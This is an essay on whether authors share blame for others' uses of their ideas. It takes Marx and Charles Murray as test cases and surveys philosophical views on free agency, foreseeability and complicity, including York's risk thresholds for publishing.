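# Is a Thinker Responsible for How Their Ideas Are Used? Marx and Charles Murray as Test Cases

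## The question and the two cases

Whether thinkers are responsible for how other people use their ideas is a question in ethics and the history of ideas. If someone publishes a theory or a finding and others later do harm in its name or with its help, does the author share the blame, and do the author's intentions matter? Philosophers and critics have defended four main answers: that blame rests with the person who acts, that authors are responsible for harm they could foresee, that they are responsible for what their ideas imply, and that effects matter more than intentions.

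Karl Marx (1818–1883) was the German theorist of communism, and governments that called themselves Marxist killed or starved millions of people in the twentieth century. Charles Murray (born 1943) is an American political scientist whose books on welfare and intelligence have influenced policy, and racists cite him too. Both men come up often in this argument, and people compare them because those who excuse one often blame the other, usually along political lines.

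The left-wing magazine Current Affairs is a fair example of one half of the pattern. Its *Why Is Charles Murray Odious?* (2017) blames Murray for a thesis that lets white Americans feel exonerated for the condition of black Americans. Its *Stalin Will Never Be Redeemable* (2023) condemns Stalin and complains that any prominent socialist can expect to be accused of being a potential Stalin. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *A Century-Old Crime Against Humanity* (2017) makes the opposite complaint, asking why communism "gets a pass" that fascism never does and answering that many academics find its promises morally superior. *The 100 million killed under Communist regimes matter*, a post on the site of the writer Razib Khan, says more bluntly that academics go easy on Marxists because they "meant well".

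None of this proves a double standard. Current Affairs objects mainly to what Murray himself wrote, and a socialist can coherently think that Stalin betrayed Marx while Murray's admirers read him correctly. The two complaints from the other side are more about leniency towards regimes and living Marxists than about Marx as an author. Nor do people's judgments always follow their politics. West (2018), in *What Marx and Nietzsche had in common*, excuses two philosophers with nearly opposite politics for the excesses of their supporters. But readers who suspect bias, in others or in themselves, have little basis for judging it until they ask the same questions about Marx and Murray, which requires defining some terms.

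### A chemist's recipe

Suppose a chemist publishes a recipe in a gardening magazine for a cheap weedkiller made from things any hardware shop sells. A reader makes a batch and pours it into a neighbour's well, and the neighbour falls seriously ill.

The chemist may bear causal responsibility for the illness, which means they helped cause it, whether or not they deserve blame. So may the magazine, the shop and whoever dug the well. The usual test is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. If the same recipe sat in every public library and the reader would have found it there, the article made little difference. Moral responsibility means being open to blame or praise for an outcome. It takes more than a causal link, since the well-digger has one and is not to blame. The reader is also an intervening agent, a person whose own free choice comes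 between an author's words and the harm. Much of the philosophical dispute is about how much of the blame shifts to that person.

The chemist's state of mind also matters. The chemist intended the poisoning if they published the recipe so that somebody would be poisoned, whether as an end in itself or as a step towards something else. Foresight is weaker. A chemist who expects someone to misuse the recipe, but publishes it anyway for the sake of the gardeners, foresees harm without wanting it. That could still be recklessness, which is seeing a serious risk and going ahead without good reason. For example, the chemist might have known that the mixture has no taste in water and that a penny's worth of bittering agent would fix that, but left it out of the recipe to save a line of print. Negligence is failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed, as when the chemist never looked up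 whether the mixture harms people.

Negligence depends on foreseeable harm, meaning harm that a reasonable person in the author's position could have expected, given the knowledge of the time. This is harder to judge when the author is long dead. Abundez-Guerra and Nobis, in *Responding to Morally Flawed Historical Philosophers and Philosophies*, allow that it may be unfair to hold past thinkers to present standards, but they say this excuses only those who did not know better, and even some of those should have known. Their example is Immanuel Kant, who relied on travellers' reports for his views about race despite warning repeatedly that such reports were unreliable. Ignorance excuses an author less when, like Kant, he already had the means to correct it.

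A use of an author's text is faithful if the text supports it, and unfaithful if it goes against the text or distorts it. Killing dandelions is a faithful use of the recipe, but poisoning a well is not, especially if the article warns readers to keep the mixture away from water. Some cases are less clear. If the chemist remarked in passing that the mixture would "see off larger pests too", a reader who poisons a dog has some support in the text. A faithful use can also do harm, as when a thousand gardeners follow the instructions exactly and the runoff kills the fish.

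### Blame, duty and law

Suppose now that the chemist did nothing wrong, because the risk was too remote for any sensible person to think of. Once the hospital telephones the next morning, the chemist knows of the danger and probably owes something, such as a printed warning, a changed recipe, or perhaps a withdrawal. So someone who deserves no blame for the past can still have a duty to act now. Conversely, a reckless chemist who has since died deserves blame but can do nothing about the harm, so whatever remains to be done falls to the magazine.

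It matters for the comparison that Marx is dead and Murray is alive. Abundez-Guerra and Nobis point out that living people can apologise, pledge to do better and make amends, while it is doubtful whether the dead can "make it up" to anyone. Marx could answer his critics until he died in 1883. After that, any duty to correct misreadings of him passed to editors, teachers and the parties that used his name. Murray published a book as recently as 2025 and can still reply to people who misuse his ideas.

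Whether the law may restrict a text is also a separate question. Someone can think the chemist gravely at fault and still oppose a ban on weedkiller recipes. Current Affairs takes roughly this position on Murray. Its article calls the rage at him entirely justified but says that keeping him off college campuses is wrong both in principle and as strategy. A government might also have grounds to restrict a text whose author is blameless, if the danger only became clear later. Indonesia bans the spreading of communist teaching, and Ukraine outlawed communist symbols in 2015, but neither law is evidence about what Marx deserves.

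### Marx and the states that ruled in his name

Marx was a philosopher, economist and journalist who spent his last three decades in exile in London. Child labour, twelve-hour shifts and other conditions in the early factories appalled him, and he set out to explain them as the ordinary working of capitalism. He argued that the owners of capital live off surplus value, the part of what workers produce that the owners keep. He expected workers to overthrow capitalism and rule through a "dictatorship of the proletariat" until society became classless, though scholars still dispute what he meant by the phrase. He wrote the *Communist Manifesto* (1848) with his friend Friedrich Engels, who also supported him financially, and published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867. He wrote very little about how a communist society would run.

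No government ruled in Marx's name while he was alive. Lenin's Bolsheviks seized power in Petrograd in November 1917, thirty-four years after Marx's death, and founded what became the Soviet Union. Communist parties later took power in much of Eastern Europe and in North Korea, China, Vietnam, Cuba, Laos and Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge ruled from 1975 to 1979. In the 1980s, according to the journal Baltic Worlds, communist governments ruled half of Europe and roughly a third of the world's population.

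In *Crimes against humanity under communist regimes*, Karlsson and Schoenhals (2008) reviewed the research on these governments for a Swedish public agency. They focus on the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia, where they have no doubt that crimes against humanity took place. They avoid the phrase "crimes of communism" because, they argue, ideologies "cannot commit crimes independently". People commit them, though they can use an ideology to make a crime look acceptable, necessary or even good. Karlsson and Schoenhals list several possible origins of the process that led to the crimes (Marx himself, the reshaping of Marxism in Russia, Lenin's coup, Stalin's revolution), but say the question cannot be settled once and for all because the answer depends on where one decides to look.

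Estimates of deaths under communist regimes run from 10–20 million to 148 million. Much of the spread comes from what each scholar chose to count. The political scientist Alex Bellamy counted only civilians whom communists deliberately killed after the Second World War. His 2012 estimate was 6.7 to 15.5 million, though he thought the true figure was probably much higher. In 2005 the political scientist Benjamin Valentino estimated 21 to 70 million for the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia alone. In 2017 the historian Stephen Kotkin wrote of 65 million premature deaths, mostly from starvation.

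Famine is the biggest item in the argument over how many deaths to attribute to communism. In 1994 Rudolph Rummel, a political scientist who tallied killings by governments, put the total at about 110 million. He left out the Chinese famine of 1958–1961 because he believed that Mao had not known the truth about it and had stopped it once he did. Rummel later changed his mind about Mao and added 38 million famine deaths, which brought the total to about 148 million. A figure like this therefore depends on a judgement about moral responsibility.

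The best-known estimate of deaths under communism is 100 million. Jacobin's *The Black Book of Communism Is a Shoddy Work of History* (2025) traces its popularity to *The Black Book of Communism*, a 1997 collection of essays by French scholars and others, and particularly to the introduction by its editor, Stéphane Courtois. Newspaper columnists, a British Conservative politician and a Washington museum have all repeated it. *How Can We "Reconcile" Communist and Nazi Legacies?*, an essay from 1995, had already given roughly one hundred million for the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia together. Courtois's subtotals come to about 94 million. He told the Los Angeles Times that he expected the final count to be "closer to 100 million, and maybe higher", but noted that records for China and North Korea were thin or nonexistent. This weakens the estimate, because Baltic Worlds reports that some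 65 million of the *Black Book*'s dead, about two thirds of the total, are Chinese.

The National Interest's *The Arithmetic of Atrocity* recounts that two of the book's main contributors, Nicolas Werth and Jean-Louis Margolin, accused Courtois of being obsessed with reaching a total of 100 million. Margolin also doubted that a single total could mean much. In Times Higher Education's *Red, the colour of stars and blood*, he asks how anyone could compare two million deaths in four years in Cambodia with 3,000 over forty years in Czechoslovakia. Karlsson and Schoenhals call the whole discussion of victim numbers "ideologically biased" and decline to go into it in detail.

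The post on Khan's site dismisses all of this and likens such quibbling to Holocaust denial. That is unfair to historians who have worked through the Soviet archives, which opened in the 1990s and supported lower figures than many Cold War writers had used. But the post has a point, since even the lowest serious totals describe a catastrophe. For judging Marx, the gap between 20 million and 100 million probably matters less than how many of the deaths came from policies that owed something to his writing, which we can't determine from the death toll alone.

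### Charles Murray

Murray grew up in Newton, Iowa, studied at Harvard and MIT, and made his career at conservative think tanks, since 1990 at the American Enterprise Institute in Washington. He calls himself a libertarian. *Losing Ground* (1984) argued that American welfare programmes had hurt the people they were supposed to help, and it strongly influenced the debate that led to the 1996 welfare reform. *The Bell Curve* (1994), written with the Harvard psychologist Richard Herrnstein, argued that intelligence had become a better predictor of success in America than family background. Penguin Random House's author biography, *Charles Murray*, ranks the two among the most widely debated social policy books of recent decades, with little exaggeration.

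Most of the anger concerned a few chapters of *The Bell Curve* on race, which called it "highly likely" that both genes and environment had something to do with racial differences in test scores. Hereditarianism is the view that differences in measured intelligence are largely genetic. The claim that this also holds for differences between racial groups is far more disputed, and mainstream scientists reject it. Murray's later books include *Human Accomplishment* (2003), *In Our Hands* (2006), *Real Education* (2008), *Coming Apart* (2012), *By the People* (2015), *Human Diversity* (2020), *Facing Reality* (2021) and *Taking Religion Seriously* (2025).

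Murray's harshest critics disagree about what he wrote. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Charles Murray*, an entry in the advocacy group's files on extremists, accuses him of using "racist pseudoscience" to explain inequality by genetic inferiority. Current Affairs also concludes that he is a racist, but it finds that file sloppy or biased and says that his statistics are more careful than most and that the trouble lies in his values. Whether racists use Murray faithfully depends on which description fits his books. The harms that critics trace to him, such as lost aid for poor families and encouragement of prejudice, differ in kind from those under communism and are far smaller in scale. That affects how much blame could be at stake, but it does not change the questions.

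### The four questions

Did the ideas make a difference? Would the neighbour have fallen ill if the chemist's article had never appeared? What would Russia, China and Cambodia have gone through without Marx? Without Murray's books, would Congress have cut welfare, or would racists have believed anything different? Nobody can rerun history, so the evidence is indirect: who read the author, when, and what they were already planning to do.

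We need to ask whether the people who used each man's ideas followed his text, and for both men we must give passages that forbid a use as much weight as passages that invite it. Writers on Marx disagree about whether his followers did so. Andrade (2018), in *The Moral Legacy of Karl Marx*, says that Marx called for armed struggle when few people could vote, never endorsed terror against innocent civilians, and had very little to do with crimes that drew more on Lenin and Mao. Hylewski (2019), in *Marks i terror*, defends the contrary thesis of the Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, that later attempts to put Marx's philosophy into practice were continuous with it.

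One question is whether the author could have foreseen the use. The answer depends on what Marx could have known in his lifetime, and what Murray could have known in 1984 and 1994. Hindsight makes almost everything look obvious, and warnings from the time are the best guard against it. In October 1994, as *A Look at The Bell Curve's Mainstream Commentators* records, the Washington Post columnist Richard Cohen wrote that the worst outcome would be the use of *The Bell Curve* "to justify an abandonment of the American underclass". Because this warning came after publication, it cannot show what Murray foresaw while he was writing, but it is relevant to everything he published afterwards.

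One question is whether the author took care, which means checking the evidence, saying plainly what does not follow from a claim, and replying to people who get it wrong. The truth of the idea also matters here because of what philosophers call inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false conclusion. The worse the results of an error would be, the more evidence an author should demand before publishing. The chemist's warning about water counts as taking care only if the people most likely to misuse the recipe would read it, and if the chemist had good reason to think the mixture safe.

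## The view that responsibility lies with the person who acts

On this view, the reader who poisoned the well is responsible, because whatever the magazine printed, the reader knew what the mixture was and could have left the well alone. People who hold this view about authors can accept that books influence readers. They claim that whoever freely decides to do harm is responsible for it, so blame does not pass back to the person who supplied the idea. *Epistemic Complicity* (Boult 2024) quotes the philosopher H. D. Lewis, who thought it an especially certain principle of ethics that nobody can be responsible for the conduct of another.

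### The boxing teacher

The oldest surviving version of the argument is probably in Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue named after a famous teacher of rhetoric, the art of persuading juries and assemblies. Gorgias argues that if a man trains at a wrestling school, learns to box and then hits his father, people should not hate athletic trainers or drive them out of the city, because they taught the skill for use against enemies and wrongdoers. He applies the same reasoning to a pupil who uses rhetoric unfairly. In W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation, the pupil, not the teacher, deserves to be "hated and expelled and put to death".

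Socrates asks in reply whether a student of rhetoric has to know what is just and unjust. Gorgias supposes that a pupil who did not know would learn it from him. Socrates then gets him to agree that someone who has learned justice is just, as someone who has learned building is a builder, and that a just person never wants to do wrong. It follows that no pupil of Gorgias could misuse rhetoric, which contradicts his earlier explanation of whom to blame when they do.

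This shows that Gorgias contradicts himself, but it relies on the idea that anyone who knows what justice is will act justly, which few people now believe. A modern teacher of rhetoric could say that he teaches speaking and leaves ethics to others, and the boxing argument would still hold. Later in the dialogue, Socrates adds that a teacher who claims to have made people good cannot reasonably blame them for being wicked. That seems right, but it applies only to teachers who promise moral improvement.

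Rachel Barney, in *Gorgias' Defense* (2010), finds a weakness in Gorgias's position that does not depend on Socrates's theory of knowledge. She points out that boxers who beat up their parents are extremely rare, which is plausibly why nobody blames boxing teachers for them. Abuse of rhetoric is common enough that Gorgias defends himself before anyone has accused him. He has also just told an audience that includes prospective pupils that rhetoric will make the doctor and the trainer their slaves, so he can hardly claim that he teaches it only for just purposes. Giving his pupils no new motive to do wrong does not excuse him either. Barney uses an example from Plato's *Republic*, in which a man has borrowed weapons from a friend who has since gone mad. Returning them would not make the friend more violent, but it would still be wrong.

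Athenians had already seen a play in which a teacher is blamed for what his student does. In Aristophanes' comedy *Clouds*, a young man learns to argue in Socrates's house, beats his father and defends the beating as just. The father then burns down Socrates's house. Barney thinks Plato's readers would have recognised the beating scene in Gorgias's example.

If Barney is right, Gorgias's example persuades us only because the harm is so unlikely, and the teacher's real excuse is that he could not have foreseen it. Responsibility would then depend on whether the harm was foreseeable rather than on who acted, so an author could be responsible even if every reader chose freely.

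### Hart and Honoré's rule

To stand on its own, the view must explain why a free choice matters even when it was likely. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré offered an explanation in *Causation in the Law* (1959), a study of how courts and ordinary people pick out causes. They argued that when someone freely and deliberately exploits a situation, knowing what they are doing, we normally trace the harm back to that person, and not further back to whoever created the situation.

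In one of their examples, A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. If a light breeze then fans the flames into the forest, A has caused a forest fire. But suppose the flames are about to go out when B, who is not acting together with A, pours petrol on them. Then B has caused the forest fire and A has not, even if A wanted the forest to burn. The thought behind this is that B, unlike the breeze, had reasons and could have walked past, so an account that treated the two alike would leave out the most important thing that happened.

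*How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) quotes the English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams on the conditions for this rule in criminal law. Responsibility passes from the first person to the second if the second is old enough, of sound mind, fully aware of what they are doing and not under pressure that the first person created. An author who fabricates evidence deprives readers of that full awareness, so a misled reader's action does much less to relieve the author of responsibility than a well-informed reader's would.

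The rule about free acts also has exceptions. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator went out and left a client's house unlocked, and a thief walked in. The thief acted freely, but the English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because theft was exactly what he should have guarded against. The rule does not settle whether authors owe the public similar care.

Persuasion makes it harder to use Hart and Honoré to clear authors of responsibility. A persuasive book gives its reader a reason to act, whereas a discarded cigarette gives an arsonist only an opportunity. Hart and Honoré did not think that giving someone a reason causes their act the way a spark causes a fire, but they treated inducing another person to do wrong as a separate ground of responsibility. So even the best-known defenders of the rule that responsibility lies with the person who acts did not use it to excuse everyone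 who talks somebody else into a crime.

### Smith on philosophers and their followers

George H. Smith, a libertarian historian of ideas, applies the view to philosophers. He was answering the novelist Ayn Rand, who called Immanuel Kant "the most evil man in mankind's history" and held that Kant had set out to corrupt people's minds. Smith thinks this description is absurd, but he argues that even if it were true, Kant would not be responsible for the later philosophers who took up his ideas, or for what they did with them.

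Smith reasons that nobody can be responsible for the thinking that other people do or fail to do. An author transmits words, and each reader has to turn them into ideas and then judge whether those ideas are clear, true and fit to act on. The author can influence that judgement but not determine it. Readers who accept a doctrine out of laziness or deference have still made a choice, and once a disciple has worked through Kant's arguments and accepted them, the beliefs are the disciple's own.

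Smith supports this with history. Historians usually distinguish six or more schools of German neo-Kantians, which were hostile enough to try to keep each other's members out of university posts. Some of Hegel's followers reached nearly opposite conclusions. If the same books can lead to such different places, the readers must be contributing a good deal. That is a fair point, and it applies to Marx, whose followers have included both parliamentary socialists and Stalin. But divergent readings show only that a text does not determine what its readers will do. It may still have made some of the worse outcomes more likely.

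Smith's argument is strongest against a disciple who complains that Kant led him astray, because the disciple could have read more carefully. It is weaker against a third party, such as a peasant whose grain the state took in the name of a book he had never read. The peasant made no judgement about the book, so the point that readers are responsible for their own beliefs does not address his complaint. He objects to what the reader did and perhaps also to what the author did, and Smith gives no separate argument for dismissing the objection to the author.

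### What the state may punish

People sometimes take a better-known argument about readers' judgement for a defence of authors. In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that two kinds of harm cannot justify a law against speech. One is the harm of coming to hold false beliefs. The other is the harm from acts that people commit merely because the speech convinced them those acts were worth doing. On his view, the state may punish the acts, but it may not cite them as a reason to ban the speech.

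Scanlon argued that autonomous people decide for themselves what to believe and what counts as a good reason for acting, so they could not accept a government with the authority to shield them from bad arguments. He wrote that when a person weighs what someone has told them and acts on it, the speaker's contribution is "superseded by the agent's own judgment". He contrasted this with giving a thief the combination to a safe, which supplies a means without affecting the thief's judgement. He also thought the state could stop an inventor from publishing a recipe for nerve gas that anyone could make in a kitchen. By that standard, the chemist's weedkiller recipe has less protection than a pamphlet arguing that the neighbour deserves to be ill.

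Scanlon later decided that the principle was too sweeping, partly because of cases such as advertising. Even in its original form, it limits what governments may do to speakers and does not clear the pamphlet's author of blame for the poisoning. The argument needs only the claim that the state must let citizens weigh reasons for themselves, although the phrase about superseding sounds like a judgment about responsibility.

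The usual limit on this freedom comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that newspapers should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, or that private property is robbery. But the state may justly punish someone who says the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, or hands the mob a placard saying it, because the words then amount to instigating a crime. The limit also makes sense on the view that responsibility lies with the person who acts. That view excuses speakers because listeners are supposed to judge for themselves before acting, and an angry mob has little time to do so.

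Most people who read *Capital* or *The Bell Curve* do so alone and at leisure, in conditions very unlike those of Mill's angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The *Communist Manifesto* is closer to the placard handed out to that mob, at least for its first readers in 1848, because it is short and Marx and Engels wrote it as a call to action. The comparison is much harder to make for someone who read it in another country seventy years later.

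### Whether one person's blame reduces another's

Much of this view's appeal comes from the assumption that there is a fixed amount of blame, so that if Stalin is wholly to blame for the terror, none is left for Marx. Robert Nozick, a libertarian who might be expected to side with Smith, rejected this assumption in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that responsibility is not like a bucket that holds less once we have given some of it out. When a woman hires a gunman to kill her husband, we can hold both the woman and the gunman fully responsible.

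Nozick's point removes a bad reason for clearing authors, but it isn't a reason to blame them. Blaming them requires an account of how one person can be responsible for what another freely does, and criminal law has had to develop one. Sanford Kadish, an American law professor, set it out in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985). He largely accepted that nobody causes another person's free act in the ordinary way. He concluded that the law needs a separate doctrine of complicity, under which people are responsible for a crime because they intentionally encouraged or helped the person who committed it.

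Kadish also noticed that nobody can do certain things through somebody else. Boult gives eating and going for a run as examples, and says killing and betraying seem to be others. The woman who hired the gunman did not shoot anyone, so we need another way to describe her part in the murder. Kadish's account is fairly lenient toward authors. An accomplice normally has to intend the crime, or at least to help with it, so an author who merely suspects that some reader will do something terrible does not qualify.

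Blomberg goes further and denies that a free act breaks the moral connection. He compares two murders, with characters loosely based on the television series *The Wire*. In the first, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots him, knowing that the shot has an 80% chance of killing him. In the second, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, 80% confident that Omar will kill Mouzone. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely chooses to kill Mouzone.

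Blomberg says no legal system he knows of would convict Stringer in the second case, because Stringer only told the truth and Omar chose for himself. Yet Blomberg thinks Stringer is as blameworthy for the killing as if he had fired the gun. In both cases Stringer moved his body (a finger in one, his lips in the other) to bring about a death, and the death came about in roughly the way he intended and foresaw. Blomberg thinks Omar is fully to blame too, but that this doesn't reduce Stringer's guilt. He allows that the legal rule may still be good policy, since a court can rarely be sure what a truthful speaker intended or could predict.

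One objection is that Omar is a less reliable instrument than a pistol, since he might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Blomberg replies that a killer who used absurdly complicated contraptions would still be responsible for the deaths, however easily the contraptions might have failed. He argues that responsibility depends on whether the killer intended and foresaw how the deaths would happen. This seems convincing, at least to people who think we can be to blame for results as well as choices. Blomberg assumes this without defending it.

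Blomberg's paper comes closest to discussing publishing in a brief example of people who post the identities of convicted criminals or political activists online so that others will attack them. It is hard to believe that the attackers' freedom clears whoever posted the names of blame. An ordinary author is in a different position from these people and from Stringer, who knows Omar personally, wants one particular man dead and can predict what will happen within days. Marx could not have known Stalin, who was four years old when Marx died. To use Blomberg's argument against an author, a critic would have to show that the author wanted the harm, and few critics of Marx or Murray can do so.

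The argument still allows some blame for other authors. Blomberg thinks it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrongdoing can deserve some blame for it, though less than Stringer does. He also thinks each person's blame should match what they intended and foresaw. If Omar kills with a cruelty that Stringer had no reason to expect, Stringer is to blame for the killing but not for the cruelty. Similarly, an author who called for a revolution might share the blame for the fighting but not for a famine fifteen years later.

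### Why bad followers make authors look innocent

Many people feel that an earlier contributor is less of a cause when someone else later does wrong, and psychologists have measured the effect. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) begins with *Carter v. Towne*, an 1870 case that Hart and Honoré discuss. A man sold gunpowder to a child, whose mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it. The child found it and was hurt. The court decided that the seller had not caused the injury, because the two women had been negligent.

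Kominsky and colleagues ran four experiments with people they recruited online. Participants read a short story in which two actions or events led to a result, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that one of the two had caused it. The action or event they rated was the same in every version of the story, while the other was either normal or violated a norm. In the first experiment, Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends, and Bill either buys the right half from a friend or steals it. In the second, Suzy and Billy log on to a computer at the same moment, which deletes some emails, and Billy either has permission to log on or does not. In the third, they set off a motion detector by arriving at the office together, and Billy either is or is not supposed to be there. The fourth involves no wrongdoing. A player wins a game with a coin flip and a roll of the dice, and the roll needed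 is either very likely or very unlikely.

| Experiment (people recruited) | What was rated as a cause | Rating when the other factor was normal | Rating when it was wrong or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bookends (60) | Sue | 4.40 | 3.37 |
| 2: computer (120) | Suzy | 4.12 | 2.13 |
| 3: detector needs two people (240 in all) | Suzy | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| 3: detector needs only one | Suzy | 4.62 | 4.53 |
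| 4: player needs both coin and dice (120 in all) | Coin flip | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| 4: player needs either one | Coin flip | 4.27 | 4.46 |

Sue does the same thing in both versions of her story, but people think she did less to cause the result when Bill is a thief. Kominsky and colleagues explain this by the alternatives that come to mind. In the detector case, when Billy breaks a rule, people readily imagine him obeying it. Suzy's arrival would not then have set off the detector, so her part seems to depend on his. If one person is enough to trigger the alarm, it would have gone off without Billy, and people no longer think Suzy did less when he breaks a rule.

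These are small stories about bookends and dice, and the volunteers rated causes, not blame. Suzy also does nothing to persuade Billy, so she is a poor stand-in for an author. Kominsky and colleagues review earlier studies that are a closer match. Those studies looked at chains in which one person's act led to another's, and people saw the first person as less of a cause when the second acted voluntarily. But the dice result weakens the support that such intuitions give to the view that free choice breaks the link, because an unlikely roll lowered the rating of the coin flip by more than two points even though dice make no choices. At least part of the effect that seems to come from the later person's freedom may be a reaction to how abnormal the later event was.

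This could distort comparisons between Marx and Murray. Stalin's crimes were so far outside the norm that people can easily imagine history without them, which may make Marx look like a minor cause whatever his real contribution was. The members of Congress who voted for the 1996 welfare reform, and the president who signed it, were doing what politicians normally do, so their actions draw less attention away from Murray, whose book they had been arguing about. If we rely on instinct, we may be more lenient with Marx because his followers did worse things.

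## The view that authors answer for harm they could foresee

On the foreseeability view, an author shares the blame for foreseeable harm unless they had a good enough reason to publish anyway. Barney's argument suggests that boxing teachers escape blame only because their pupils hardly ever hit their fathers. If so, a teacher who had every reason to expect it would share the blame. The reader who used the chemist's work to poison the well can still be fully to blame, and the dispute is over whether the chemist is to blame as well.

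### Douglas on scientists

The philosopher Heather Douglas defends the view for scientists in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), starting from what we expect of everyone. Suppose a farmer burns the brush off a field in a dry summer and the fire spreads to the neighbours' land. The farmer wanted only a clear field but is responsible for the damage, whether through negligence or recklessness. But the risk must be unjustified. Someone who speeds through a city for fun is reckless, while someone who speeds to get an injured person to hospital is not.

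Negligence is the more disputed of the two. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, one of the main debates about knowledge and blame is whether people are responsible for consequences they did not foresee. Someone who thinks they are not would excuse a farmer who never thought the fire might spread. Douglas uses the law's test, which asks what a reasonable person would have done. That seems right, since otherwise people could avoid blame by deliberately not thinking about the risks. The question matters for authors because critics can often show that a danger was obvious at the time but can rarely show that the author had it in mind.

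Douglas then asks whether a scientist's job changes any of this. A role usually adds responsibilities. Parents owe their children special care on top of what they owe everyone else. Occasionally a role removes a responsibility, as when defence lawyers keep quiet about a client's past crimes that the rest of us would have a duty to report. But lawyers can do this only because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering crime.

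The physicist Percy Bridgman claimed a similar exemption for scientists in 1947, arguing that the search for knowledge could accept no handicaps. Douglas replies that we do not value knowledge above everything else. If we did, we would hand over our children for chemical testing, which might be the only way to learn exactly how some substances affect the human body. She adds that nobody else does scientists' share of thinking about consequences. Governments can regulate a technology, but a finding can change how people see themselves as soon as it is public, and only the scientists could have chosen a different project or presented the results differently. So scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent, and are responsible for some unintended uses of their work.

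Society could move this responsibility from scientists to overseers, but Douglas thinks scientists would lose their freedom as a result. Many important choices come in the middle of a project, when researchers decide how to classify doubtful data or what to do about a surprise, and readers of the final report may never know about them. Overseers would have to follow the work at every stage and have the power to overrule the researchers. They might also miss dangers. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, some of the scientists worried that the explosion would start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and wipe out human life. One of them, Hans Bethe, worked on the problem and concluded that it was impossible. Douglas doubts that anyone outside the project could have thought of the danger and ruled it out.

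She thinks the vast majority of research should continue, sometimes with changes in how scientists go about it, and that it is very hard to justify forbidding any line of inquiry. Her later paper, *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* (2021), describes a shift in the same direction among writers on research ethics, who now tie the freedom to do research to social responsibility instead of treating the two as opposed.

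The trade-off also applies to authors, whose overseer would be a censor. In 1843, the Prussian government shut down the newspaper Marx edited. If authors want to be free of censors, it is reasonable to expect them to think about the risks themselves.

Douglas's claim that the person doing the work is best placed to see the dangers applies less well to Marx. Bethe could work out what a bomb would do, but knowing *Capital* well does not help anyone predict what a party in another country will do fifty years later. Murray is closer to Douglas's scientists, because he wrote about policy for readers who were then arguing about it, and he could see who his allies were.

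### York's two principles

Douglas leaves open how much risk is too much. Kyle York (2020), in *The Philosopher as Moral Activist*, tries to be more exact and applies the idea to philosophers. His "negative principle" is that if an argument would create too great a risk of foreseeable serious harm to others, its author has a moral duty not to publish it, unless publishing brings comparable moral benefits. His "positive principle" is that if publishing an argument would make preventing serious harm sufficiently more likely, the author has a duty to publish it, unless doing so has comparable drawbacks. Serious harm includes death, injury, emotional trauma and the loss of basic rights, but not offence. York means these as moral duties, and he thinks authors should keep the legal right to act otherwise.

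York judges authors by the risks they take, whether or not harm follows. In one of his examples, Petra and James both publish the same argument for eating meat, and York asks us to assume that the argument is wrong. Susan, a vegetarian, reads James's article first and starts eating meat, so Petra's article makes no difference when she reads it later. York thinks Petra may still have done wrong, because she took the same risk as James. On this approach, showing that history would have gone the same way without a book may clear its author of the harm, but not of having risked it.

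York's negative principle is that publishing is wrong if P(h) ≥ x, where P(h) is the probability of serious harm and x is a threshold between 0 and 1. He does not say what x is, but he suggests that it is probably the same as for other risky activities and might vary with how bad the harm would be. In his dinner party example, a host who is 99% sure that the food is not poisoned should not serve it, so x must be below 1% when the harm is death.

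This is a very demanding standard for a popular book. If each of 100,000 readers has a one in a million chance of doing something terrible because of the book, the chance that at least one of them will is nearly 10%, far above the host's limit. Almost any widely read book about politics or religion would exceed that limit, so the verdict on such books would nearly always depend on York's exception for comparable benefits.

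The formula covers uncertainty about what readers will do, but authors can also be unsure what is right. York's fifth case involves both kinds of uncertainty. Petra is 90% confident that eating animals for pleasure is permissible. She also thinks there is a 50% chance that her article will persuade Susan, who would then eat 52 animals over the next year, so the expected result of publishing is 26 dead animals. To decide whether that is acceptable, York assumes that if animals matter, their lives are ten times as important as Susan's pleasure in eating them. He gives her pleasure a value of 1 and multiplies each outcome by Petra's confidence in it.

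| | Animals matter (10%) | Animals do not matter (90%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petra publishes | −10 × 0.1 = −1 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Petra does not publish | 10 × 0.1 = 1 (or 0) | −1 × 0.9 = −0.9 (or 0) | 0.1 (or 0) |

The alternative zeros are for people who think that not publishing is neutral. Either way, Petra should not publish, even though she is fairly sure she is right.

The table does not include the 26 animals. The 50% chance of persuading Susan would halve both the harm and the pleasure, so it would not change which option is better. The ten-to-one ratio decides the result. At 90% confidence the break-even ratio is nine to one, so someone who thought the animals' lives only five times as important would get a total of 0.4 and should publish. York chose ten as an illustration, and the calculation does not establish the real ratio. But when the harm of being wrong is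 much greater than the benefit of being right, high confidence alone is not enough to justify publishing. An author who was 95% sure of a claim would still need the harm to be less than nineteen times the benefit.

An author might get around this by being completely certain, as political writers often are. York replies that nobody is entitled to 100% confidence on such questions, so the calculation should use the level of confidence justified by the evidence and by other experts' disagreement. Otherwise, the most fanatical authors would have the most freedom to publish.

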